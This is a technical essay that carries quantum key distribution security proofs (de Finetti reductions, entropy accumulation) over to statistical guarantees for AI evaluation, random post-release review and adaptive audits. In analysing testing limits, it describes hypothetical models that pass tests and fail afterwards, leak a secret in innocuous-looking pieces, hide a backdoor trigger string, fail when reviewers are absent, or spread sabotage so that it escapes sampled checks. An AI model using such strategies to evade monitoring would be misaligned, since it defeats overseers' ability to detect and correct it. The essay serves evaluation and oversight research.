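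**A bound over all single-round attacks** has a counterpart for only one of the adversaries, the system that coordinates its failures across rounds. In a pass/fail test, testers can cover every i.i.d. behaviour by doing the calculation for every failure rate, as in the 2,000-round example.

This doesn't help against an attacker who chooses the inputs. In key distribution, quantum mechanics ensures that an eavesdropper who learns about bits in one basis causes errors in the other. The error rate in a random sample therefore limits what the eavesdropper can know under any attack, including attacks nobody has thought of. No comparable law connects a model's answers to 1,000 sampled prompts with its answer to an unusual prompt that an attacker writes later.

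**The option to abort** has a counterpart in some uses of AI. Eve can block every photon, and then no theorem could give Alice and Bob a key. The proof in Tupkary's thesis therefore divides the possible single-pair states into two groups. States in the first group would almost always make the protocol abort, so they need no further analysis. For the second group, the proof limits Eve's knowledge and sets the key length by the worst case. An abort is harmless because nobody has used the key yet.

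A company can do something similar with work it can hold back. It could have a model write 10,000 code changes, inspect a random 1,000 and discard the whole batch if it finds a failure. This doesn't work in a live conversation, because the user sees each answer before anyone has checked its batch. Refusing to release a model after a bad test is also a kind of abort, but the company decides before the attacker has acted, whereas Alice and Bob decide afterwards.

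**Privacy amplification** has no counterpart in AI testing. Alice and Bob can turn a long string that Eve partly knows into a shorter one she doesn't know, and they make up for much of the security lost in the extension by shortening the key further. Nobody knows how to compress 10,000 model outputs, a few of them harmful, into 9,000 that are all safe.

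## Counting the dimension, and what to do when it is too large

A hypothetical model holds a secret in 20 pieces and can leak one piece per answer. Harm occurs only if 20 rounds release all 20 pieces. A system that coordinates its answers can release each piece exactly once, in random order, so it always leaks the whole secret.

A system whose rounds are independent and identical can't keep track of what it has already leaked. If it releases piece $i$ with probability $q_i$, its chance of releasing all $n$ pieces in $n$ rounds is

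$$n!\;q_1q_2\cdots q_n \;\le\; \frac{n!}{n^n},$$

because there are $n!$ possible orders and the product is largest when all the $q_i$ are equal. For 20 pieces this is about $2.3\times10^{-8}$, or once in 43 million runs.

This is the same arithmetic as in Vovk's list of numbers without repeats. The prefactor in a de Finetti reduction has to cover the gap, so it must be at least $n^n/n!$. That is 43 million for 20 pieces and $2\times10^{21}$ for a 52-card deck. By Stirling's approximation, this bound is close to $e^n/\sqrt{2\pi n}$, which grows faster than any fixed power of $n$.

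The prefactor $(n+1)^{l-1}$ is polynomial in $n$ only if the number of outcomes $l$ is fixed, but here $l$ equals $n$. For 20 pieces, the exact coefficient is $\binom{39}{19}$, about 69 billion. With the uniform mixture, the coefficient must be this large because the mixture makes every set of counts equally likely, so it produces "one of each" with probability exactly $1/\binom{39}{19}$.

### Where the reduction starts to help

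Suppose a proof for independent rounds limits the probability of some bad event to $e^{-cn}$. For a system with $m$ possible inputs and $l$ possible outputs, the reduction turns this into

$$\exp\bigl(-cn + m(l-1)\ln(n+1)\bigr),$$

which is below 1 only once $cn$ exceeds $m(l-1)\ln(n+1)$. Take $c = 0.01$, which is roughly the rate at which a system that fails in 1% of rounds loses its chance of a clean record. The table gives the break-even point for pass/fail scoring. Its last column uses the sharper product formula, in which the $n_j$ rounds with input $j$ contribute a factor of $n_j+1$.

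| Possible inputs | Break-even, general formula | Break-even, rounds spread equally over inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 650 rounds | 650 rounds |
| 10 | 9,100 | 6,500 |
| 100 | 117,000 | 65,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 million | 650,000 |

Beyond the break-even point, the bound falls quickly. With ten inputs, the general formula gives a bound of 1 at 9,100 rounds and one in a million at 10,700. More detailed scoring requires more rounds. Using three grades instead of two doubles the exponent and raises the break-even point for ten inputs to about 19,800 rounds.

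Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible prompts of ten tokens. If each counts as a separate input, the general formula breaks even at about $10^{54}$ rounds.

In the product formula, inputs that never occur contribute nothing. But if all $n$ prompts in a test are different, each contributes a factor of 2, and the prefactor is $2^n$. This grows much faster than $e^{-0.01n}$ shrinks, so extra rounds make the bound worse until prompts begin to repeat. To outweigh the $2^n$, the error proved for independent rounds would have to more than halve with every round. The bound is weak here because the argument relies on swapping rounds with the same input, and no two rounds share an input.

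### Recording less

If the bad event depends only on which rounds fail, an analyst can ignore the prompts and answers and keep only the scores. Shuffling the rounds makes the scores exchangeable, so the prefactor is $n+1$ however many prompts exist. In the example, the reduction breaks even after 650 rounds.

This works only if the bad event is still visible in the scores. A scorer who reads the leaking model's answers one at a time may find each piece harmless and record 20 passes. To see the leak, the scorer has to note which piece, if any, each answer contains. That makes 21 outcomes, and the prefactor for 20 rounds is about $1.4\times10^{11}$. Multiplying by $2.3\times10^{-8}$ gives a useless bound of about 3,200. No bound below 1 could hold, because a coordinated leak succeeds every time.

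Scores alone also don't show which prompts led to failures. As a compromise, testers can sort prompts into types, such as ten languages, and keep a pass/fail record for each type. The reduction then covers users who change the mix of languages, as long as the prompts within each language still come from the same distribution.

The bound doesn't cover an attacker's choice within a type, because somebody who knows one failing prompt can send it every time, however low the average failure rate for that type. Dividing prompts into smaller types leaves less room for this. However, each new type in the example requires about 650 more rounds, which is feasible for a few hundred types but not if every prompt is its own type.

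### Using facts about the system

A known symmetry reduces the exponent to the number of parameters that remain free, as in the example of a model whose failures don't depend on the language. Lancien and Winter (2016), in *Flexible constrained de Finetti reductions and applications*, make use of other kinds of knowledge too. For a permutation-invariant distribution $P$ over $n$ rounds with $l$ possible outcomes each, they prove

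$$P \;\le\; (n+1)^{3l^2}\int F\bigl(P,Q^{\otimes n}\bigr)^2\; Q^{\otimes n}\,dQ .$$

The fidelity $F$ measures how much two distributions overlap, from 0 if they have no outcome in common to 1 if they are identical. The original reduction uses the same mixture for every system, whereas this one puts most of its weight on i.i.d. behaviours that resemble the given system.

Testers who draw their own prompts know the prompt distribution exactly. In Lancien and Winter's reduction, an i.i.d. behaviour with a different prompt distribution gets a weight of at most $F^{2n}$, where $F$ is now the fidelity between the two prompt distributions. If $F = 0.99$, the weight after 2,000 rounds is at most about $3.5\times10^{-18}$.

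But the larger exponent outweighs this gain in short tests. Ten prompt types with pass/fail scoring give 20 outcomes, so the exponent is 1,200, compared with 19 in the ordinary reduction for rounds without inputs. The small weight offsets the large prefactor only after about 810,000 rounds. Lancien and Winter obtain the formula as a special case of a quantum one, and a proof written for ordinary probabilities could probably improve on it.

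### Light has no natural limit on dimension

Physicists had to deal with infinite dimension early, because a pulse of light can contain any number of photons. According to *Security proofs for practical QKD* (2025), applying the postselection technique directly to optical systems incurs an infinite penalty.

A cleverer proof can't remove the need for a limit on the dimension in general. Renner and Cirac (2008), in *A de Finetti representation theorem for infinite dimensional quantum systems*, point to symmetric states of $N$ particles, each of dimension $N$, in which any two particles remain highly entangled. (Entangled particles have a joint state that no mixture of separate states can reproduce.) A quantum version of the shuffled deck has this property. Its $N$ particles fill $N$ levels, one in each, and swapping any two of them flips the sign of the joint state. A joint measurement on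 two particles detects this sign flip every time in this state, but at most half the time in any i.i.d. mixture, however large $N$ is.

Two ordinary cards from a large deck are almost independent, and Diaconis and Freedman's bound of $k(k-1)/2n$ holds for any number of card values. AI test records are ordinary data, so the quantum counterexample doesn't apply to them. But the deck is still a counterexample to a reduction when the event involves all the cards.

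**Squashing** is the physicists' form of coarse-graining. A squashing map is a proof step that replaces the incoming light with a small system without changing the statistics of Bob's detector. One design keeps signals with few photons and replaces the others with labels, called flags, that record what the detector did. Nahar and colleagues found that none of the existing methods for infinite-dimensional detectors worked robustly with the postselection technique, and built a variant that does. *Imperfect detectors for adversarial tasks with applications to quantum key distribution* (2025) explains that a proof can use this variant before the postselection step and the older flag method afterwards.

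Squashing preserves everything Alice and Bob measure, because the detector statistics stay the same. Pass/fail scoring does not guarantee this, as the leaking model shows.

### Testing for a small dimension

Renner and Cirac instead have Alice and Bob check by experiment that their signals are effectively low-dimensional. They shuffle the signals, pick $k$ of them, and measure one of two components of the light wave, $X$ or $Y$, on each. They abort if any result is too large. If all the results are small, almost all the other signals very probably have low energy, and low-energy light occupies a space of limited dimension.

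The proof combines a sampling argument with a fact about light. The sampling argument is that a property absent from a random sample is rare in the rest. The fact about light relates $X$ and $Y$, which Alice and Bob can measure, to the energy, which they need to bound. If a signal gives a large value of $X$ or $Y$ with probability at most $\delta$, its energy is high with probability at most $4\delta$ plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the threshold rises.

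If $n+k$ signals remain after the test, the probability that the test passes while more than $k$ of them lie outside the small space is at most

$$8k^{3/2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{k^3}{49(k+n)^2}\right).$$

With Renner and Cirac's illustrative proportions, this bound falls below 1 only at about 9 trillion signals. Measuring a larger share of the signals reduces the number needed. For example, measuring 3% of 100 million signals gives a bound of about $10^{-15}$. But the full argument then sets aside 15% of the signals, including the measured ones, and lets another 12% be arbitrary. As with Renner's earlier theorem, those arbitrary signals make the result unsuitable for claims about rare failures.

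Lancien and Winter used the same test to derive a reduction that multiplies the error by about $(Cn)^{n^\alpha+n^{2\beta}}$, where $C$ is a constant, $\alpha$ lies between 2/3 and 1, and $\beta$ is below 1/2. This factor grows faster than any power of $n$ but more slowly than any exponential, so a proof with error $e^{-cn}$ still gives a bound below 1 once $n$ is large enough. For $c = 0.01$, that takes more than 10 billion rounds even with the most favourable values ($C = 1$, $\alpha$ close to 2/3 and a negligible second term).

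*Security of continuous-variable quantum key distribution against general attacks* (2012) combined an energy test with the postselection technique and reported a great improvement on the earlier de Finetti proofs. Leverrier, one of its co-authors, later judged that this still wasn't enough. *Security of continuous-variable quantum key distribution via a Gaussian de Finetti reduction* (2017) explains that the energy test has to limit the number of photons in every signal, and that this limit has to grow with the logarithm of $n$. The loss from extending the security proof to general attacks then grows faster than any power of $n$, which leaves no useful bound for runs of a million to a billion signals.

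Leverrier's solution was to find more symmetry. Some protocols that encode information in the continuous components of light behave the same way if Alice and Bob first send all their signals through matching networks of beam splitters and phase shifters. Such networks mix the signals together, which is a much stronger operation than reordering them. Four variables are enough to describe a state with this symmetry, including everything Eve holds, compared with $4n$ for an arbitrary state. The energy test then only has to limit the total number of photons, $K$, and the error against general attacks is at most

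$$\frac{K^4}{50}\,\varepsilon .$$

For a million signals and $K$ of 10 million, the factor is $2\times10^{26}$. The simple formula for BB84 gave $10^{90}$, so this system of infinite dimension has a smaller factor than one of dimension four. The i.i.d. analysis is also easier, because it has to cover only Gaussian attacks, whose states are fully described by averages and correlations. Leverrier compensates for Eve's extra information in the same way as the 2008 postselection proof, so the later square-root correction probably applies here too.

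Alice and Bob have to enforce the symmetry by multiplying their data by a random matrix. For a million signals, the matrix has two million rows and two million columns. Leverrier says this step takes a lot of computation and hopes that later proofs can avoid it.

A language model would have a comparable symmetry if its chance of failure depended only on a request's meaning, not its wording. The number of inputs would then fall from the number of possible texts to the number of possible meanings. But jailbreaks often work because a model refuses a request in one wording and grants it in another. Testers can't impose this symmetry by shuffling the prompts, since that changes their order but not their wording.

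### Learning without the independence assumption

*Learning Properties of Quantum States Without the IID Assumption* (Fawzi, Kueng and colleagues, 2024) starts from algorithms instead of security proofs. An algorithm that estimates a property of a quantum source is usually guaranteed for $k$ independent, identical copies. The paper shows how to convert such an algorithm into one that works on $N$ systems that may be correlated or even come from a malicious source.

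The converted algorithm shuffles the systems, measures a randomly chosen number of them in a fixed way, and then runs the original algorithm on $k$ of the others. The early measurements remove most of the correlation, for the same reason that the remaining tosses of an unknown coin are nearly independent after you have watched thousands of them. By then you know the coin's bias, so seeing one more toss barely helps you predict the next.

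If $d$ is the dimension of one system and $\varepsilon$ the required precision, the conversion adds an error of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{k^3d^2\log d}{N\varepsilon^2}}$$

to the worst error of the original algorithm on independent copies. So $N$ has to grow in proportion to $k^3d^2\log d$. Fawzi and colleagues note that no general theorem of this kind can avoid a dependence on dimension.

The dependence becomes much weaker if the original algorithm measures one system at a time, with measurements chosen before it starts. The added error is then of order

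$$\sqrt{\frac{k^2\log^2\! N\,\log d}{N\varepsilon^2}} .$$

Going from two qubits ($d=4$) to ten ($d=1{,}024$) multiplies $k^3d^2\log d$ by about 330,000 but $k^2\log d$ by only 5. The restriction helps because it rules out joint measurements, such as the check for a sign flip between two particles, and leaves a list of separate results, which behaves more like ordinary data.

A benchmark has the same form when testers fix the prompts in advance and run each in a fresh conversation. A test in which an expert adapts each prompt to the last answer does not. But AI testers gain little from the formula, because their data are already ordinary. Its error is also additive, so it works poorly for rare events. Tightening the error target from 5% to one in a million multiplies $N$ by at least 2.5 billion.

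The definition of success is more useful to them. Fawzi and colleagues hold back one system at random and compare the algorithm's prediction with the state of that system, given everything the algorithm has seen. Suppose a source tosses a coin once and then produces either all zeros or all ones. Before the toss, the chance of a one in any round is a half, but a good algorithm should identify which run it is in and predict zero or one accordingly. Likewise, if an operator tossed a coin to choose between a careful and a careless version of a model, a test report should describe the version that is running.

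The algorithm must not have access to the hidden system's position in the original order. Fawzi and colleagues show that if the comparison takes that position into account, no algorithm can keep its error probability below 1/4 for every source, even when it only has to estimate how often a yes/no result is "yes". This is because, in a finished record, the result of an identified hidden round is already either a pass or a failure, and the other rounds may give no information about which. Random sampling can support a claim about the failure rate among untested rounds, but not about any particular one.

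### Could an AI evaluator run a dimension test?

Part of Renner and Cirac's method carries over easily. Suppose a company has a million finished conversations and a list of 100 types of request, fixed in advance. An auditor picks 10,000 conversations at random and finds that every one of them fits the list. With 95% confidence, at most about 300 of the million don't fit. (For yes/no results, Renner and Cirac prove a general inequality that would give a margin of 4.2 percentage points here, but the exact count gives 0.03%.)

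The auditor can then analyse the conversations that fit and count the other 300 as failures, which adds 0.03 percentage points to the failure rate. This works even if some of the users were attackers, because they had already acted when the auditor drew the sample. The auditor has to write the list before reading the sample, because otherwise every sampled conversation would fit by construction.

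The other part of the method, the fact about light, has no known counterpart for AI systems. When a signal lies in a space of dimension $d$, a fixed set of $d^2-1$ numbers determines the result of every measurement on it. But if we know only that a prompt is a French role-play request, we can predict almost nothing about the answer. Two prompts of the same type may differ by a single word that triggers a backdoor, and a random sample of that type could easily miss that word.

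An evaluator could instead examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. If they always stayed close to a small set of patterns, that would look more like a low-energy signal. But the evaluator would still have to prove, by some means other than sampling, that small departures from those patterns can't change the answer.

Developers can also make the dimension small by design, though not if users can type anything into a text box. If a system accepts only 1,000 fixed requests, then $m$ is 1,000 and an attacker has no further choice within a type. Testers could run each request 1,000 times. If they saw no failures in the million rounds, they could say with 95% confidence that every request has a failure rate below about 1%. If the model doesn't change or remember earlier rounds, this limit applies to each attempt, whichever request an attacker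 picks.

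## When the system has memory or can change after the test

Suppose a system counts its rounds, passes the first 1,000 and fails every round after that. An auditor who picks half of 2,000 finished records at random will almost certainly catch it. But if the second 1,000 prompts come from users, those users will have acted on the answers before the auditor picks any records. Shuffling the prompts beforehand doesn't help, because the system still fails from round 1,001 on, whichever prompts come then.

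### Parallel and sequential devices

Arnon-Friedman defines permutation invariance for parallel devices, which receive all their inputs before they answer. Alice and Bob can therefore impose this invariance by shuffling the inputs and then putting the outputs back in the original order.

A sequential device answers each round before it receives the next input. Most AI systems work this way, and their users react to the answers. A prompt such as "make that shorter" refers to an earlier answer, so shuffling the turns of a conversation would produce a different conversation.

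A sequential device whose parts can't communicate between rounds is a special case of a parallel device. Arnon-Friedman explains that if the parts can communicate, neither kind of device is a special case of the other, and a theorem about parallel devices may not apply to a sequential one.

Links between rounds complicate security proofs even for parallel devices. In ordinary key distribution, the postselection theorem lets a proof focus on collective attacks. Jandura and Tan (2021), in *De Finetti Theorems for Quantum Conditional Probability Distributions with Symmetry*, looked for a similar result for devices that Alice and Bob can't open. They proved a de Finetti reduction for devices with the symmetry of the CHSH game, using a mixture that contains only behaviours quantum theory allows. For $n$ rounds, its prefactor is $(n+1)^2$, or about 4 million when $n = 2{,}000$. But the resulting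 security bound still has to cover an eavesdropper more powerful than one limited to collective attacks.

Jandura and Tan also show that this extra power can matter, by constructing two protocols that a general quantum attack can tell apart but no collective attack can. The difference under a collective attack is exactly zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by any prefactor, however large. The difference appears only when the input in one round influences the output in another, which can't happen in a collective attack. Restricting the attacker to collective attacks is therefore not straightforward, though Jandura and Tan leave open whether another form of reduction is possible. Their result doesn't contradict the earlier reductions, which bound the probability of a single event rather than the difference between two protocols.

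### Entropy accumulation

For devices that work in sequence, physicists have a method that needs no shuffling. It uses entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits. A toss of a fair coin has one bit of entropy, and a toss of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47. Alice and Bob need to know how unpredictable their whole list of outputs is to Eve, because this limits the length of the secret key they can extract. The entropy accumulation theorem, which Dupuis and colleagues proved in 2016, gives a lower bound on this unpredictability by adding up contributions from each step.

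In each step, the device reads its memory, produces an output, may reveal some side information to Eve, and passes an updated memory to the next step. Alice and Bob also record a score, such as whether they won a Bell game. As Arnon-Friedman presents it, the theorem doesn't limit the memory, but it does limit the dimension of each output. Alice and Bob must also be able to work out the score from the output and side information without disturbing them. Finally, each step's side information must reveal nothing new about earlier outputs. Without this last condition, a device could behave well for $n-1$ steps and then reveal all its outputs in the last one, leaving no secrecy.

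The theorem also needs a bound for single steps, called a min-tradeoff function. For each possible winning rate, this function gives an amount of entropy that a step is certain to produce, whatever is in the memory, if its chance of winning equals that rate. Let $t$ be the lowest value of this function over all the winning rates that Alice and Bob would accept. If they don't abort, the total entropy is more than

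$$nt-\mu\sqrt n, \qquad \mu = 2\bigl(\log_2(1+2d)+G\bigr)\sqrt{1-2\log_2(\varepsilon p)} .$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of one output, $G$ is the steepest slope of the tradeoff function (rounded up), $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error and $p$ is the probability of not aborting. (The entropy on the left is the "smooth min-entropy", which measures how many nearly perfect random bits Alice and Bob can extract.)

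With one-bit outputs, $G=3$ and $\varepsilon p = 10^{-10}$, $\mu$ is about 87. If every step contributes at least half a bit, a million steps give at least 500,000 − 87,000 = 413,000 bits. The formula gives a negative number for 10,000 steps and becomes positive only at about 31,000. It doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs or the size of the memory, whereas the prefactor in a de Finetti reduction grows rapidly with the number of inputs.

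The theorem holds without permutation invariance because the single-step bound covers every state the memory could be in. It therefore doesn't matter when a weak step occurs or whether it was part of the device's strategy.

Averaging over histories can overstate how much randomness Alice and Bob can extract. Arnon-Friedman gives an example that amounts to a device whose first output is a fair coin toss. If it lands heads, all later outputs are heads too, and if it lands tails, all later outputs are fair tosses. Over a million steps, the average entropy is about 500,000 bits, but anyone who guesses "all heads" is right half the time, so Alice and Bob can extract only about one bit. The theorem avoids this error by using the worst history, in which the later steps contribute nothing.

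### What an AI evaluation would have to supply

A similar argument for AI would count failures instead of entropy. Suppose the chance of a failure in the next round is at most $p$ after every possible history. Then the chance of $r$ or more failures in $n$ rounds is no higher than it would be with independent failures at rate $p$. Even a system with unlimited memory couldn't exceed this limit by bunching its failures.

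The difficulty is proving that the bound holds after every history. Alice and Bob get this bound from physics, because a device with more than a 75% chance of winning the CHSH game must produce some secret randomness, whatever its memory contains. AI testers have measured only an average over the histories that came up in the test. If a model passes 1,000 short conversations, the testers still don't know how often it fails after 200 turns, or when it reads notes it wrote last week.

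Developers can reduce the problem by limiting the system's memory. If a system can be in only 100 memory states, testers can run 1,000 prompts in each one. If they find no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on the test distribution is below about 0.76% in all 100 states. Testers can't do this for an agent that keeps free-text notes, because the number of possible notes is enormous.

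An AI evaluation would also need a counterpart to the condition on side information, namely that later rounds can't turn earlier passes into failures. The model that leaks a secret in 20 harmless-looking pieces breaks this condition, because the last piece makes all the earlier ones harmful.

In device-independent protocols, Alice and Bob choose at random in each round whether to test the device or use it to generate key. Their test score therefore covers the same period in which they generate the key, whereas most AI evaluations end before users start using the system. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that a finite certification cannot by itself limit how a system behaves if that behavior changes after testing.

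### Random checks after release

Operators can keep testing after release. Suppose an operator sends each answer to a reviewer with probability $q$, using random numbers that the system can't predict. Every failure has a chance of $1-q$ of escaping review, whatever happened before. So the chance that $r$ failures all escape is

$$(1-q)^r .$$

If the operator checks 1% of answers, a system that fails 300 times has about a 5% chance of escaping detection, but one that fails only once has a 99% chance.

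| Share of answers checked | Reviews per million answers | Failures needed for a 95% chance of catching one | Chance that a single failure escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 | 99% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 29 | 90% |
| 50% | 500,000 | 5 | 50% |
| 95% | 950,000 | 1 | 5% |

The system can choose when to fail. It can behave perfectly for a year, or decide after each failure whether to risk another. For every such strategy, the probability that it fails at least $r$ times without a reviewer catching any of the failures is at most $(1-q)^r$. If it keeps failing until a reviewer catches it, an average of 99 failures go uncaught when $q=1\%$. The reviewers read answers given to real users, so there is no artificial test environment for the system to recognise.

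The bound holds only if the system's behaviour can't affect its chance of review. If reviewers check only during office hours, a system that knows the time can fail at night. Reviewers also miss failures. If they overlook half of them at random, the chance that 300 failures all go undetected rises from 5% to 22%.

Catching a failure helps only if somebody acts on it. Take again the system that fails 3,000 times a day. With 1% checked, the first failure to reach a reviewer is on average the 100th, after about 48 minutes. But if reviewers take a day to read it, the system fails another 3,000 times in the meantime.

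Random checks fit well with a safety case like the one by Buhl and colleagues, in which sabotage takes $Z$ bad actions. If $Z$ is 50 and the operator checks 5% of actions, a complete sabotage has a 7.7% chance of escaping every check. Where a single action could do unacceptable damage, the operator has to check every action of that kind before it takes effect. This is practical for actions the operator can recognise in advance, such as bank transfers, but much harder for a harmful line in ordinary-looking code.

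### Tests that allow people to look early

People tend to look at the results of random checks as they arrive, but ordinary statistical tests don't account for this. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who recalculates an ordinary p-value after every case, and stops as soon as it looks significant, is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

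One solution is to treat the test as a series of bets. The tester starts with one unit of play money and bets against a hypothesis in every round, at odds that would be fair or unfavourable if the hypothesis were true. The tester's wealth $M_t$ is then a nonnegative supermartingale, which means that it never falls below zero and that, whatever has happened so far, its expected value after the next round is no higher than its present value. Ville's inequality limits how often such a gambler gets rich by luck:

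$$\Pr\bigl[M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t\bigr] \le \alpha .$$

For $\alpha = 5\%$, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the tester stops on reaching 20, the expected wealth still can't exceed the starting value of 1, so the chance of holding 20 can't exceed 1/20. Because the inequality holds for all rounds at once, the tester can check the wealth after each round and stop at any time.

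Suppose testers want to reject the hypothesis that a system fails at least 1% of the time, and bet that the rate is really 0.1%. Each pass multiplies their wealth by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the expected multiplier is

$$0.99 \times \frac{0.999}{0.99} + 0.01 \times 0.1 = 1,$$

and at higher rates it is lower. With no failures, their wealth reaches 20 after 332 rounds. A tester who fixed the number of rounds in advance would need 299, so the freedom to stop at any time costs 33 rounds. After one failure, the testers can simply continue, and they reach 20 after 587 rounds in total if no other failure occurs. A test designed in advance to allow one failure would need 473.

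Singh shows that a bet of this form doesn't require independent rounds, only that the chance of failure under the hypothesis is at least 1% in every round, given everything that came before. Rejecting the hypothesis therefore shows only that the rate fell below 1% at some point during the test, and the system may fail much more often later.

To detect a later change, an operator can bet in the other direction, against the hypothesis that the failure rate never exceeds 0.1%. But a single running bet reacts slowly after a long good period. If the operator bets on a rate of 1%, each pass now shrinks the wealth by about 0.9%, and after 10,000 passes almost nothing is left. If the system then starts failing 10% of the time, the wealth reaches 20 only after about 43 failures.

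The operator can instead divide the initial stake into 10,000 equal parts and start betting with a new part in each round. The part that starts when the system changes has no earlier losses, and it brings the total to 20 after about six failures. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is still at most 5%. This method comes from the statistics of change detection, and Zhou and colleagues use it for auditors who need time to discover a model's weaknesses.

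### An audit with two opposed hypotheses

Zhou and colleagues study audits in which the auditor uses earlier results to decide what to test next. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a given share of all inputs (5% in their experiments) and on which the model's average score is below a threshold. An auditor who looks for hard cases can't estimate the model's average score, so they test two other claims.

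The **model's null hypothesis** is that no failure mode exists, so rejecting it shows that the model has a failure mode. The **auditor's null hypothesis** is that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within a budget of $m$ rounds and will pick only failing groups from then on. Rejecting it means the model has passed this particular audit.

In each round the auditor picks a group, draws a random case from it, scores the model's answer and updates a bet against the null hypothesis that the model meets the accuracy threshold. Suppose the threshold is 85% and the auditor bets that the model's true accuracy on the chosen group is 60%. A wrong answer multiplies the auditor's wealth by 0.40/0.15, or about 2.7, so four wrong answers in a row take it past 20. A right answer multiplies it by about 0.7. The auditor can also use earlier scores to decide how low an accuracy to bet on.

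The bet against the auditor's null hypothesis starts only at round $m$. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test could do better than chance before then, because any early results are compatible with an auditor who finds a failure mode just before the budget runs out. The audit stops as soon as either bet reaches 20. The two hypotheses can't both be true, so the total chance of a false rejection stays at 5% even with both tests running.

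Their first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark, with simulated scores. In three versions the model was weak in chemistry, with accuracy ranging from 25–40% in the worst version to 60–77% in the mildest. A fourth version had no failure mode. The threshold was 85%, each audit could use up to 250 questions, and the researchers ran 100 simulations of each setting. The automated auditor wasn't given the subject labels. It retrained small neural networks after every score to predict where the model was weak.

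This adaptive auditor found failure modes much more often than auditors with a fixed sampling plan. The best results came from learning the accuracy to bet on and spreading the stake over many starting times. An auditor who knew the weak group from the start could finish in 15 to 25 questions. No method reported a failure mode when none existed.

Auditors with a fixed plan often passed models that did have a failure mode. Zhou and colleagues note that these results are mathematically correct, since the models did pass those audits, but that readers could mistake them for evidence of robustness. They prove that passing shows the absence of failure modes only as the audit budget grows without limit, and only if the auditor is certain to find any failure mode eventually. A report of a passed audit therefore has to include evidence that the auditor is good at finding failures.

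The second experiment audited a system that uses a language model to extract facts about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers in 88% of 2,268 comparisons, which would have passed the 83% threshold, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories. The auditor worked from the text alone, yet it sampled the less accurate categories more often, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between accuracy and sampling frequency.

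Zhou and colleagues assume that the scores for a given input are independent draws from one distribution. They allow the auditor to adapt but not the model. If the model has memory, rejecting its null hypothesis still shows that it performed below the threshold at some point. A pass is much weaker evidence, because the model could have done well on each group while the auditor was testing it and badly afterwards.

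An operator can combine this kind of audit with random checks during use. The auditor can review extra answers from groups that look weak, as long as every answer keeps at least a 1% chance of review. The chance that 300 failures all escape review is still at most 5%.

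## When the attacker chooses the inputs

Suppose a model has no memory, answers every request independently and never changes after the test. Then there is no correlation for a de Finetti reduction to correct. But the model may still fail every time on one input, and an attacker who knows that input can send it every time.

The reduction extends a bound from independent to correlated behaviour within one protocol, so the same rule must pick the inputs in both cases. An ordinary test draws inputs from the test distribution $D$, whereas an attacker might always send the failing input $x^*$. To use the reduction against that attacker, a developer would first need a bound for independent behaviour when every input is $x^*$. The memoryless model behaves independently and fails on $x^*$ with probability 1, so no bound below 1 can hold, and the prefactor only makes the bound larger.

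### One bad input among 2¹²⁸

Suppose a system accepts strings of 128 bits, the length of 16 characters of plain text, and fails on exactly one of them. There are about $3.4\times10^{38}$ such strings. A billion random tests include the bad one with probability

$$\frac{10^9}{2^{128}} \approx 3\times10^{-30}.$$

The testers will almost certainly see no failures, and they can correctly report with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below three in a billion, but an attacker who knows the string succeeds on the first attempt.

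Running more random tests is not a practical way to find the bad string. A computer that had run a billion tests per second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in 800 billion of finding it. By the density-ratio rule, an attacker who sends one string out of $2^{128}$ uses 128 bits of selection, and a billion tests without a failure give no useful bound beyond about 28 bits.

An attacker who planted the string already knows it. Any other attacker has to find it, and the difficulty depends on how much the system's answers reveal. If the answers reveal only a pass or a failure, the attacker has to guess, just like the testers. If each answer also reveals how many of the leading bits are right, the attacker can correct the first wrong bit after each attempt and will reach the bad string within 129 attempts. Random tests can't use this information, because each draw is independent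 of earlier results. So searching can easily find a failure that sampling has practically no chance of finding.

### Claims about a whole family of tasks

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, ICML 2026) asks when a limited number of tests can support a claim about every task of a given kind. It defines a task as a distribution over items, such as prompts, and a rule for scoring the answers. A model $f$ has an average loss $\mu_t(f)$ on task $t$, which is its failure rate when scoring is pass/fail.

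A capability over a family of tasks $T$ is any quantity that depends only on the distributions of the model's scores on the tasks in $T$. One example is the risk profile, which lists $\mu_t(f)$ for every task. Another is the worst-case risk,

$$\sup_{t\in T}\mu_t(f).$$

The claim's meaning depends on the family of tasks. If the only task is "answer a prompt drawn from $D$", the worst-case risk is the average failure rate on $D$. If each input is a separate task, the worst-case risk is the failure rate on the worst input, which an attacker who chooses inputs exploits.

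Wu and colleagues make assumptions that favor the tester, who knows the whole family, can choose each query after seeing the earlier scores, and can use items from outside the family. The model stays fixed throughout. But the tester sees only the scores, and for every model in some class, the method must give an estimate within $\varepsilon$ of the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$.

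### The price of unrelated environments

Wu and colleagues first consider $m$ environments, each a different distribution of test cases. These could be ten languages or a hundred kinds of customer. They prove that if nothing relates the environments to one another, estimating the failure rate in all of them takes a number of samples of order

$$\frac{m}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The proof uses environments with one prompt each and sets $\varepsilon$ to one percentage point. For each prompt, a fair coin toss decides whether the model fails on it 48% or 52% of the time. An estimate within one point reveals how the coin landed. Telling 48% from 52% with 95% reliability takes about 1,700 samples, and the results in one environment provide no information about the others, so 100 environments take about 170,000 samples. Choosing the queries adaptively doesn't avoid this, because some environment always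 gets no more than the average number of queries.

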